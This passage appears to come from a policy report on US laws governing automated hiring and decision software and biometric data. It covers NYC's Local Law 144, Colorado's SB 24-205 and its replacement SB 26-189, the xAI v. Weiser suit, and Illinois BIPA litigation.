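DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's phone line for public services. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

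But lost calls cannot explain why there were so few complaints. Even if everyone had complained by phone and three quarters of the calls had been lost, two complaints would mean there were probably only about eight attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million people. A more likely reason is that applicants rarely know they have anything to complain about. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant whose employer illegally failed to give notice will usually not know that a tool was used.

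#### What the city has done since

DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to 10 of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt report. The agency promised to fix how it handles complaints, consult the technology office and check whether companies renew their audits each year. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. It also would not commit to fully investigating the problems the auditors found.

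Wright and colleagues write that the law does not allow DCWP to look for violations on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that it does. DCWP's answer to the auditors supports Timko and Schmidt, because the agency attributed its reliance on complaints to limited resources.

Its resources have since grown. By May 2026 the agency had a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, and authorization for 561 staff, the most in its history, although only 409 were in place (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). Levine told the council that the next new positions would go toward major new laws. He listed more than a dozen enforcement targets, from delivery apps to a used car dealer, but did not mention a case under Local Law 144. A first penalty under such a well-known law would have been worth mentioning, though the omission does not prove there were no cases.

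Council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP that same month. The office would take complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties. The council held a hearing on AI in October. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. If DCWP applies that strategy to hiring software, researchers will be able to test the effect of stricter enforcement while the definition of a covered tool stays the same.

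### Why so few employers published

At least four reasons could explain why there were only 18 reports. Employers may have decided that the narrow definition did not cover them, seen no risk of getting caught, followed legal advice to keep bad results private, or not used such tools.

There is some direct evidence that employers fell outside the law's narrow definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the Cornell researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Reid Skibell, a New York lawyer, told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out of it" by deciding that it does not apply. But the 23 answers do not show how many employers used no software and how many used it but gave its score too little weight for the law to apply. Only 7% of the sample replied, and a company that knew it was breaking the law had good reason not to reply.

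Some employers seem to have misread or stretched the definition. A few posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on such tools. That is not enough to exempt them, because the definition also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion. Another employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its software was not covered.

Weak enforcement probably matters just as much, because it lets employers interpret the definition in their own favor without anyone checking. Penalties can reach about $550,000 a year, more than the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. But if an employer thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is at most about $550 a year, and an audit could easily cost more.

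#### Missing bad results

Legal advice is a plausible explanation for why employers don't publish audits, because publishing one can be riskier than breaking the law. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while one that posts nothing risks only a city fine. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to publish the audit.

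The published results fit this account. The 18 employers' reports included 13 different audits with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing business said in the interviews that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

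The ratios could be high for reasons other than employers withholding audits. Comparing candidates with the median can hide gaps near the top, as in the example above, and employers left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small. Vendors also know about the four-fifths guideline and may adjust their software to meet it. The interviews are therefore better evidence than the ratios that employers withheld audits, but they do not show how many did.

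Researchers could use a change in federal policy to test this explanation. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Impact ratios are evidence for such cases. If employers had mainly feared federal investigators, more of them should have published audits after that date. Fear of private lawsuits would not have changed as much. Nobody seems to have repeated the Cornell count since then.

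#### Whether employers used the tools at all

Low use is the hardest explanation to check, because there are no reliable figures on how many employers in the city use tools that the law covers. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but they include programs that schedule interviews or summarize résumés, which the law mostly leaves out. Some employers gave up their tools because of the law. One told the Cornell researchers that it uses such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Its lack of a report is therefore a sign that the law changed its behavior, but outsiders can't tell it apart from an employer that broke the law.

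The narrow definition and weak enforcement seem to best explain why there are so few reports, and legal caution helps explain why the published ones look so good. The city could learn more by requiring every large employer to file a short statement on whether it uses hiring software and how much weight the output gets. This would distinguish employers that use no tools from those that consider themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues suggest the simpler change of covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result. They also recommend a central public archive of audits.

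### Whether the law changed who gets hired

No published study seems to have measured the effect of Local Law 144 on hiring. Wright and colleagues argue that the law makes that effect impossible to know, because the public cannot see which employers use the tools or how the impact ratios change over time.

Even complete audit records would not be enough to measure the law's effect on hiring, because they would cover only New York and start only when the law did. Researchers would also need figures on hiring by sex and race for New York before July 2023, and for another city before and after that date. Large employers already send the federal government yearly counts of their workers by sex, race and job category, which might provide a rough measure. But those counts cover everyone on the payroll, so they change slowly even if a company starts hiring very differently.

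Any effect would also be hard to detect in a citywide comparison if few employers responded to the law. Suppose the law raised the share of women among new hires by 2 percentage points at the employers that responded, and those employers did 5% of the city's hiring. The citywide share would rise by 0.1 points, far too little to distinguish from normal changes in the job market. The measured effect could shrink further if comparison cities such as Chicago also benefited, since a vendor that improves its software for New York will probably sell the improved version there too.

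Researchers could avoid some of these problems with an experiment. They could apply to the same national companies for jobs in New York and in other cities, using applications that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's sex or race. A smaller gap in callbacks in New York would be a hint that the law had worked, though without similar data from before July 2023 it might only reflect a long-standing difference between the cities.

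The direction of any effect is also uncertain. If employers drop biased software, discrimination should fall where their recruiters are fairer than the software and rise where they are more biased. The law requires no figures on how recruiters treat applicants. The city has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)), but it would also have to cover rejected applicants to help answer this question.

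## Colorado's AI law, repealed before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law against discrimination by automated decision tools. New York City's audit law covers only hiring and promotion, and mainly makes employers publish test results. SB 24-205 also covered loans, housing, health care and other services, and it would have made companies responsible for preventing discrimination. It never took effect, because the legislature postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which starts on January 1, 2027.

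### What SB 24-205 would have required

The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision about a person or are a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, someone could get a job, loan, home, insurance, health care, schooling, government services or legal services. Software that scores loan applicants would have counted as high-risk, but a spam filter would not.

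The law would have required developers, which make such systems, and deployers, which use them on people, to take reasonable care to protect Coloradans from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, where a court asks what a careful company would have done. A company would not have broken the law just because its software produced a biased result.

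xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors a person or group. Because the definition included impact, it could still have covered a lender that never looked at race if its software turned down Black applicants more often for no good business reason. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing civil rights law, so the main new duty was to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

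The law required deployers to have a risk-management program and to complete an impact assessment for each system, repeated every year and after any major change. The assessment would describe the system's purpose, its data, the known risks of discrimination and what the company had done about them. Developers had to give deployers the information they needed for the assessments, and both had to tell the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. A company that did all of this would be legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the assessments.

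The law would have required a large landlord that used software to screen tenants to assess the software each year and tell applicants about it. If the landlord rejected an applicant, it would have had to give the main reasons, let the applicant correct mistakes, such as an eviction record that belonged to someone else, and offer an appeal. The landlord would have kept the assessments private unless the attorney general asked for them, so researchers would have had less to read than in New York even if the law had taken effect.

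### Who wanted the law changed

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law with "reservations", warning that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. Less than a month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser joined several members of Congress and Denver's mayor in asking for a delay until January 2027. That August Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, called it "really problematic".

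Polis called a special legislative session the same month, partly to fix the law. Legislators could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and deployers, so they only postponed the law's effective date. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* gives the original date as February 2026 and the new one as June 30, 2026.

Companies complained that the law was complex and expensive to follow. The developer of a general chatbot may not know that a customer uses it to rank job applicants, which would make the risks of that use hard to assess. A national company would also have had to build a compliance program for one state, with little guidance on how much care was reasonable. Critics said these burdens would push businesses out of Colorado.

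Consumer groups most valued the duties that companies disliked. A rejected applicant knows only her own result, but discrimination by software usually shows up as a pattern across thousands of people, and the developer and deployer have the data to find it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, the privacy group that supported California in the AB 2839 case, describes the duties as important safety and testing requirements. EPIC also objects that people cannot sue under either version of the law.

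The companies' case depended on the assessments being costly, and the consumer groups' case depended on the assessments uncovering discrimination that companies would otherwise have missed and would then correct. Nobody had the facts to settle either point, but a year or two of enforcement might have provided evidence on both.

In March 2026 Polis published a framework that dropped the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and relied on notices to consumers. His office said the framework had broad support from industry and consumer advocates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). EPIC's criticism of the resulting bill suggests that advocates' support had limits.

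### *X.AI v. Weiser*

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, before anyone had introduced a bill to replace the law. It argued that building an AI model is protected expression. xAI chooses the data that Grok learns from and then adjusts how Grok answers, so on this view Grok's answers are xAI's speech, much as a newspaper's choice of articles is the newspaper's. The company cited *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. If xAI has to keep Grok from producing output with a discriminatory impact, the company argued, it has to change what Grok says about contested subjects such as race.

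The argument is stronger for an essay than for a credit score. SB 24-205 covered Grok only when somebody used it in a consequential decision. If a bank asks Grok to rank loan applicants, the ranking is part of a lending decision, and federal law has banned discrimination in lending since the 1970s. Rejecting applicants in words does not exempt a bank from that ban. xAI can fairly reply that it trains one model for everybody, so a change made for loan decisions could alter Grok's answers to other questions.

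The Supreme Court has not settled how far AI output counts as the developer's speech. xAI relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which treated a platform's selection of posts as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a concurrence that this might not hold when a company leaves the choices to an AI tool.

xAI also objected that the law banned some discrimination while favoring another kind, because the definition excluded uses meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exemption was narrower than this quotation suggests. It covered only efforts to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes, such as advertising a job more widely. It also permitted such efforts without requiring them, which makes it hard to see how it forced xAI to endorse anything.

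xAI also argued that key terms were too vague and that Colorado was regulating business in other states. xAI is based in California and has no office in Colorado, but the law protected Colorado residents wherever a company built or ran its software.

#### The Justice Department's argument

On April 24 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government reports that this was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law. The department became a party to the Colorado case, whereas it later filed only a statement of its views in the Minnesota nudification case. It could join in Colorado because xAI had included an equal protection claim, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the government join any such case that the attorney general certifies as important. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the judge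 had to admit the government under that law.

The department argued that SB 24-205, a law against discrimination, was itself discriminatory. The law required deployers to watch for differences between groups in their software's output. The department said that some differences will always appear, and that a company that fears a penalty will adjust its software until they disappear, even if no court has found anything unlawful, so "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The department also objected to the diversity exemption, which it said allowed companies to treat people differently by race or sex without the justification that the Constitution demands, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

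Whether the main argument succeeds depends on how a company removes a difference between groups. Suppose a lender's software marks applicants down if graduates of their college often default, and this lowers the scores of many Black applicants. The lender could add points to Black applicants' scores, but that treats people differently by race, and courts would almost certainly reject it. Or it could remove the college default rate from every applicant's score, so that the same rule applies to everyone.

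The department could answer that choosing a rule because of its racial effect is also suspect. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who passed, but it decided the case under federal employment law and left the constitutional question open. If courts accepted the department's argument, many laws against disparate impact would be at risk, most of them unrelated to AI.

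#### The order of April 27

No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. On the day the department joined, the parties asked the court to suspend the case and told it that Weiser would delay enforcing the law. Weiser gave up little by agreeing, because he had criticized the law and expected the legislature to rewrite it.

*Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) approved the agreement three days later. It bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

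News reports and law firms disagree on whom the order protects. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. But the order's wording is not limited to xAI, so it appears to protect every company. *Trump v. CASA*'s limits on injunctions matter less here because Colorado consented to the order. A settlement like this can therefore suspend a state law more completely than a court victory, without any judge finding a problem with the law.

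### What SB 26-189 kept and dropped

The House passed the replacement on May 9 by 57 votes to 6, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

| Duty | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
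|---|---|---|
| Care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Assessments | Risk-management program and yearly impact assessments | None, but companies keep records for three years |
| Notice | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation | Main reasons for an adverse decision, the system's role and the data used | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; details of the data on request |
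| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | By a trained person who can overturn the decision, if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, up to $20,000 per violation | Same, but with 60 days to fix a violation where possible, until 2030 |

The first two rows contain the biggest changes. Discrimination by software remains illegal in Colorado, but Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* leaves it to the state's older civil rights laws, under which victims can sue. The bill adds that developers and deployers are liable according to their share of the fault, and that a developer is not liable if a customer used its software in a way the developer never intended. It also voids contracts that shift liability for one company's own discrimination to another. Colorado thus replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with clearer liability after it happens,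 and that liability helps only people who discover the discrimination and can afford a lawyer.

A rejected tenant will learn that a score played a large part in the decision and can ask what data went into it, but the statute does not require the landlord to say why her score was low. The rules on human review are more specific than before. The reviewer must look at the original evidence and may not simply defer to the software. But a company can refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define.

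SB 26-189 is broader than its predecessor in that it gives small companies no special treatment. But it largely exempts health-care providers and their contractors except when they act as employers, and it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on insurance algorithms. EPIC complains that many of the most likely users of such software are exempt.

The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 and two fifths of one position for the first year, which is very little for a law that covers employers, banks, landlords and schools. New York City's experience suggests the risk of giving an agency a new AI law without new staff. Each January, starting in 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases he has filed and how many companies he has given time to fix a violation. But that requirement is in the same subsection as the 60-day period for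 fixing violations, which expires on January 1, 2030, so the statute guarantees only two reports.

### The rules and the lawsuit

Colorado Attorney General Weiser must adopt detailed rules before January 1, 2027. His office released a first draft on August 11 and a revised draft on October 6, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It held a hearing on October 26 and does not seem to have announced final rules by early December.

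The most important dispute is about when software influences a decision. Under the October draft, the state presumes influence if the output concerned the applicant, the person deciding looked at it, and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the person independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the test confuses correlation with causation.

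He has a point. Suppose a recruiter and a program each reject 80% of applicants, and neither affects the other. The program will still have rejected about 80% of the people the recruiter rejects, and all of those decisions would look influenced. If both are good at spotting weak applicants, they will agree even more often.

But without a presumption, Colorado could end up like New York City, where employers decide for themselves whether the city's law applies to them. Only the company knows how its staff used the score, which is a good reason to make it produce the evidence.

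The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the compliance deadline. Technology and banking groups made similar requests at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around. Consumer groups asked for stricter rules. A lawyer for EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

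The lawsuit may make these arguments academic for a while. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to request its injunction. If Weiser adopts them on December 21, for instance, the company has until January 18, and the judge will then need time to decide. SB 26-189 would therefore take effect on January 1 while the attorney general remained unable to enforce it, and he could never penalize violations from that period. (The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, read the order as setting a deadline of June 11, 2026, but the docket showed no such request by November 16.)

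xAI's case is much weaker against the new law, which no longer contains the duty of care or the diversity exemption. The company could still attack the duty to give customers information about Grok as compelled disclosure, though a court might apply the easier *Zauderer* test. It may also have trouble showing that the law covers it. SB 26-189 exempts general chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that purpose. xAI told the court that personnel managers can use Grok to screen résumés, so it may have to choose between advertising that use and staying outside the law.

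### What other states chose

Texas and Illinois both had AI laws in force on January 1, 2026, but they took opposite positions on whether a state has to prove intent. Texas's HB 149 bans developing or using AI systems with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not show intent. It also set up a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes some rules for companies testing new products. Illinois's HB 3773 covers only employment but bans uses of AI that have the *effect* of discriminating. It forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits, and it requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and firing.

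If an employer ranked applicants by a measure like the lender's college default rate, a rejected applicant in Illinois could win by showing that the measure kept out Black candidates without good reason. Under HB 149, the Texas attorney general would have to show that the employer chose the measure in order to keep them out. Few companies write down such a motive, and with machine learning the employer may not have chosen the measure at all, because the software selects it.

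Texas and Illinois are useful to compare because their laws have the same starting date and opposite standards. But federal employment law already bans unjustified disparate impact in both states, although federal agencies have given such cases low priority since April 2025. The rules for an employer in Houston and one in Chicago therefore differ less than the state laws do, and researchers would need a lot of data to detect the effects of that difference.

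California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law, and its rules start on the same day as SB 26-189. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the California rules apply only if software substantially replaces human judgment. An employer avoids them if a person who understands the software's score reviews it along with other information and has the power to decide differently. Colorado's law would still cover that employer if the score affected the outcome. But California requires more of the companies it covers, which must tell people in advance how the software works and, with some exceptions, let them either opt out or appeal to a human. Separate California civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, make clear that employers can be liable for biased software.

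Because both states' rules start on the same date, neither state can serve as an unregulated comparison for the other. But California's rules offer another natural experiment because they apply to companies with annual revenue above about $28 million. Researchers could compare companies just above that line with companies just below it, which should otherwise be similar. They would have to leave out some smaller companies, because the rules also cover those that handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or that earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing personal data.

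Connecticut tried to pass a broad AI law before Colorado did. Its Senate approved a bill in 2024 that served as a model for SB 24-205, but Governor Ned Lamont opposed it and it died in the House. The state finally passed a law in 2026. Some duties began on October 1, including one that has little to do with bias. Employers that send the legally required notice of a mass layoff must disclose whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. These disclosures could produce useful data on jobs if employers answer candidly.

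Virginia's legislature passed a bill much like Colorado's in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden start-ups and that existing laws already protected consumers. Virginia would have been a good comparison for Colorado, since legislators in both states wanted the same kind of law and only one governor signed it, but Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

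### Enforcement under older laws

States can also act against AI companies without an AI law. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, alleged that Earnest had failed to test its lending software for disparate impact. The software used the default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Campbell relied on existing consumer protection and lending laws.

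Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models, write policies for managing their risks and report to the state. These duties resemble those Colorado repealed, but Massachusetts imposed them on one company after an investigation, whereas Colorado would have imposed them in advance on everyone its law covered. The settlement therefore provides no information about lenders that Massachusetts has not investigated.

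Texas applied its law against deceptive business practices to an AI company's claims about accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarizes patient records, and at least four Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained dangerous fabrications. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but in September 2024 it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to warn customers about harmful uses.

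Claims like this are hard to prove. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. A state that asks for the evidence behind an advertisement can learn a lot without writing any technical standards. But this only works against companies that make specific claims, so it would miss an employer that uses a biased program without making any claims about it.

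These cases complicate any comparison between states with and without an AI law. Massachusetts would appear on a map of AI laws to have no general rule on automated decisions, yet it made a lender test its software for bias. Colorado's well-known law was repealed before it led to any such testing.

### What a law never in force can teach

Companies had two years to prepare for SB 24-205, and some probably did. They may have assessed their software, dropped risky products or asked vendors for documents, in which case the law could have reduced discrimination without ever taking effect. Nobody seems to have published figures on this, and the law had not yet required anyone to file a report. The delays may also make later laws less effective. Companies that paid for assessments in 2024 wasted at least part of the money, so companies may have less reason to prepare for SB 26-189.

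The law's influence on other states is easier to trace. Virginia passed a similar bill, and the first version of the Texas law also resembled Colorado's before its sponsor rewrote it to focus on intent. Brennen found that by 2026 states had largely stopped passing broad laws of this kind. In Strumpf's model, neighboring states learn from the result of a state's trial, but Colorado repealed its law before there was one. Other states could see the lobbying, the lawsuit and the governor's regrets, but they couldn't learn whether the assessments would catch any discrimination.

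Even the political lesson is uncertain. Colorado's Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers and still could not keep a general duty of care, which suggests that the duty would be hard to keep elsewhere. But Colorado also had a governor who disliked the law from the start, and the wait before it took effect gave opponents two more years to change it. The Trump administration singled the law out in its December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, and a federal proposal was still targeting it in July 2026, after its repeal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Illinois passed its ban on discriminatory effects three months after Colorado passed its law, and the ban took effect on schedule. It was limited to employment and amended a civil rights law that employers already knew, so a narrower version of Colorado's idea may be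 politically possible.

The history of SB 24-205 cannot show whether such a law reduces discrimination. Its replacement, SB 26-189, will also be difficult to study because it does not require companies to record how their software treats different groups. Mortgages are a partial exception, since the federal government publishes data on most applications, including the applicant's race and sex and the lender's decision. Researchers could compare the gap in rejection rates between groups in Colorado with the gap in neighboring states, before and after January 2027. But SB 26-189 will change mortgage lending the least, because federal law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants their reasons, and the state will accept the federal notice if it also meets the state's requirements.

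## Face-scanning laws in Illinois, Texas and Washington

Colorado left enforcement of its AI law to the attorney general, and the New York City agency in charge of the hiring law mostly waited for complaints. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) instead includes a private right of action, so people can sue a company that scans them unlawfully. It covers biometric data, meaning body measurements that can identify a person, such as fingerprints and face scans. Texas's biometric law, in force since 2009, and Washington's, passed in 2017, leave enforcement to the attorney general. The three states therefore allow a comparison of private and public enforcement over a much longer period than any of the newer AI laws.

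### What the three laws require

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington (2017 law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before taking the data | Written notice and written consent | Notice and consent, not necessarily written | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Who can sue | Anyone whose rights the company violated | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional, or actual damages if higher | Up to $25,000 | Set by the state's consumer protection law |

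The Illinois amounts come from the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, which also lets winners recover their lawyers' fees.

Washington's law is much weaker than the other two. The Washington State Legislature's *Enrollment, disclosure, and retention of biometric identifiers* requires a company to do only one of the three things in the table. The duty applies to data used for a "commercial purpose", which mainly means selling or disclosing it for marketing, according to Eduverse's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)*. A factory with a fingerprint time clock would usually have no duty. Vote Smart's *Regulates Commercial Use of Biometric Data* lists further exceptions for photographs, video and security uses such as preventing shoplifting. Texas is the better comparison for Illinois because its law covers the same kinds of scans.

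BIPA is easy for employers to obey because it lets them make signing a consent form a condition of employment. A signed form may be the only difference between a lawful fingerprint time clock and an unlawful one.

### Lawsuits in Illinois

People rarely sued under BIPA in its first decade. That changed with *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in January 2019. A mother had sued after an amusement park scanned her 14-year-old son's fingerprint for a season pass. Six Flags argued that the scan had not harmed him, but the Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of his rights under BIPA was enough grounds to sue.

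Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, counted 12 BIPA suits filed in federal court in 2018 and 173 in 2020. They examined 909 federal suits filed between January 2015 and September 2024. Workers brought 58% of them, mostly over fingerprints, and consumers brought the rest, mostly over face scans. The count leaves out suits that stayed in state court, for which no complete records exist.

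Chamber of Progress' *Who Benefits from BIPA* (2023), an earlier study by a technology industry group, found that 88% of suits were about time clocks at work. The study covered 296 federal and 381 state filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023). Including state filings cannot explain the whole gap between 88% and 58%, because even if all 381 were about time clocks, about 73% of the federal filings must have been too. Either consumers brought a growing share of suits after early 2023, or the two studies classified cases differently.

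#### Facebook and Clearview

The largest BIPA settlement came from Facebook, which had scanned faces in users' photos to suggest whom to tag. It agreed to pay $650 million, and a judge approved the deal in February 2021. About 1.6 million people in Illinois filed claims and received roughly $400 each. That November, Facebook shut down its face recognition system worldwide and promised to delete the scans of more than a billion people. The settlement was probably one reason, though regulators elsewhere were also pressing the company.

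BIPA also changed how Clearview AI does business. The company collects photos from public websites and lets customers search them by face. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. Since 2022 or earlier, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors, according to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026). BIPA does not apply to state and local agencies, so the police could keep using the database.

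A separate class action sought money for everyone in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 it offered the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. People in Illinois would get ten shares each, people in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Texans and Washingtonians would get only one because they could not sue under their own states' biometric laws. Since the company and its conduct were the same in each state, the ten-to-one ratio is a rough estimate of what BIPA's right to sue is worth.

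It is only rough because nobody negotiated on behalf of the people who would get one share. All the named plaintiffs who approved the deal came from the four favored states, so the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, threw out the settlement on July 13, 2026. The judges did not object in principle to paying the class with a stake in the company, but their ruling left the class still without money more than six years after the first suits.

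### Damages for every scan

BIPA sets damages "for each violation", which left open whether repeated scans of the same worker count as one violation or many. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that she had a separate claim for each scan. Three of the seven justices dissented, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023).

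For a worker who scans a finger at the start and end of each shift, 250 days a year, the damages at the lower rate would be

2 scans × 250 days × $1,000 = $500,000

for a single year. At the higher rate they would be $2.5 million. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion to 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each. The court replied that judges could award less, since BIPA says only that a winner "may" recover these sums, and that the legislature had not meant to destroy businesses.

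Actual payments were far smaller. White Castle settled for $9.4 million, or about $990 for each of 9,500 people before legal fees, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois heads off accrual precedent for biometric data privacy damages*. The railway company BNSF lost the first BIPA jury trial in October 2022, when the jury found one violation for each of 45,600 truck drivers. At $5,000 per violation, the damages came to $228 million, but the judge set the award aside and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver before fees.

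Both companies thus paid roughly what a law with one modest payment per person would have required. But the threat of a bankrupting verdict may have mattered. The defense law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon argues in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* that plaintiffs' lawyers used that threat to inflate their demands. A company with a good defense might pay $990 per worker rather than risk $1.8 million.

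#### The 2024 amendment

On August 2, 2024, Illinois changed BIPA so that a person can recover damages at most once if a company repeatedly takes the same biometric data by the same method. The worker in the example can now claim $1,000 instead of $500,000. An employer with 100 such workers would still owe up to $100,000, many times the cost of having them sign a form. The amendment also made clear that an electronic signature counts as written consent.

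The legislature did not say whether the limit applied to scans made before that date, and federal trial judges disagreed. Judge Elaine Bucklo ruled in November 2024 that it did. Judge Georgia Alexakis ruled the opposite nine days later, and Bucklo changed her mind the following March.

The Seventh Circuit settled the question for federal courts on April 1, 2026, holding in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the limit on damages applies to pending cases. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick explain the reasoning in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively, Reversing Three Illinois Federal Court Decisions*. Under Illinois law, a change to people's rights and duties normally applies only to later conduct, while a change to remedies can also apply to pending cases. The judges treated the limit as a change to remedies because the legislature had amended only the section on damages, not the one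 on companies' duties. The plaintiffs objected that *Cothron* had made every scan a violation and that the amendment wiped out millions of dollars they were already owed. The judges answered that *Cothron* decided when a person can sue, not how much a court must award.

In August a federal judge let a class action against Union Pacific proceed for potentially more than 22,000 truck drivers (Bilyk, 2026, *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific*). Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said he had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times. Under the old reading of the law, which allowed up to $5,000 for each scan, his claim could have been worth $7.5 million, but he can now recover at most $5,000 in total. The most that 22,000 drivers could now win is $110 million. Under the old reading, it would have been $165 billion if they had all scanned as often as Clay.

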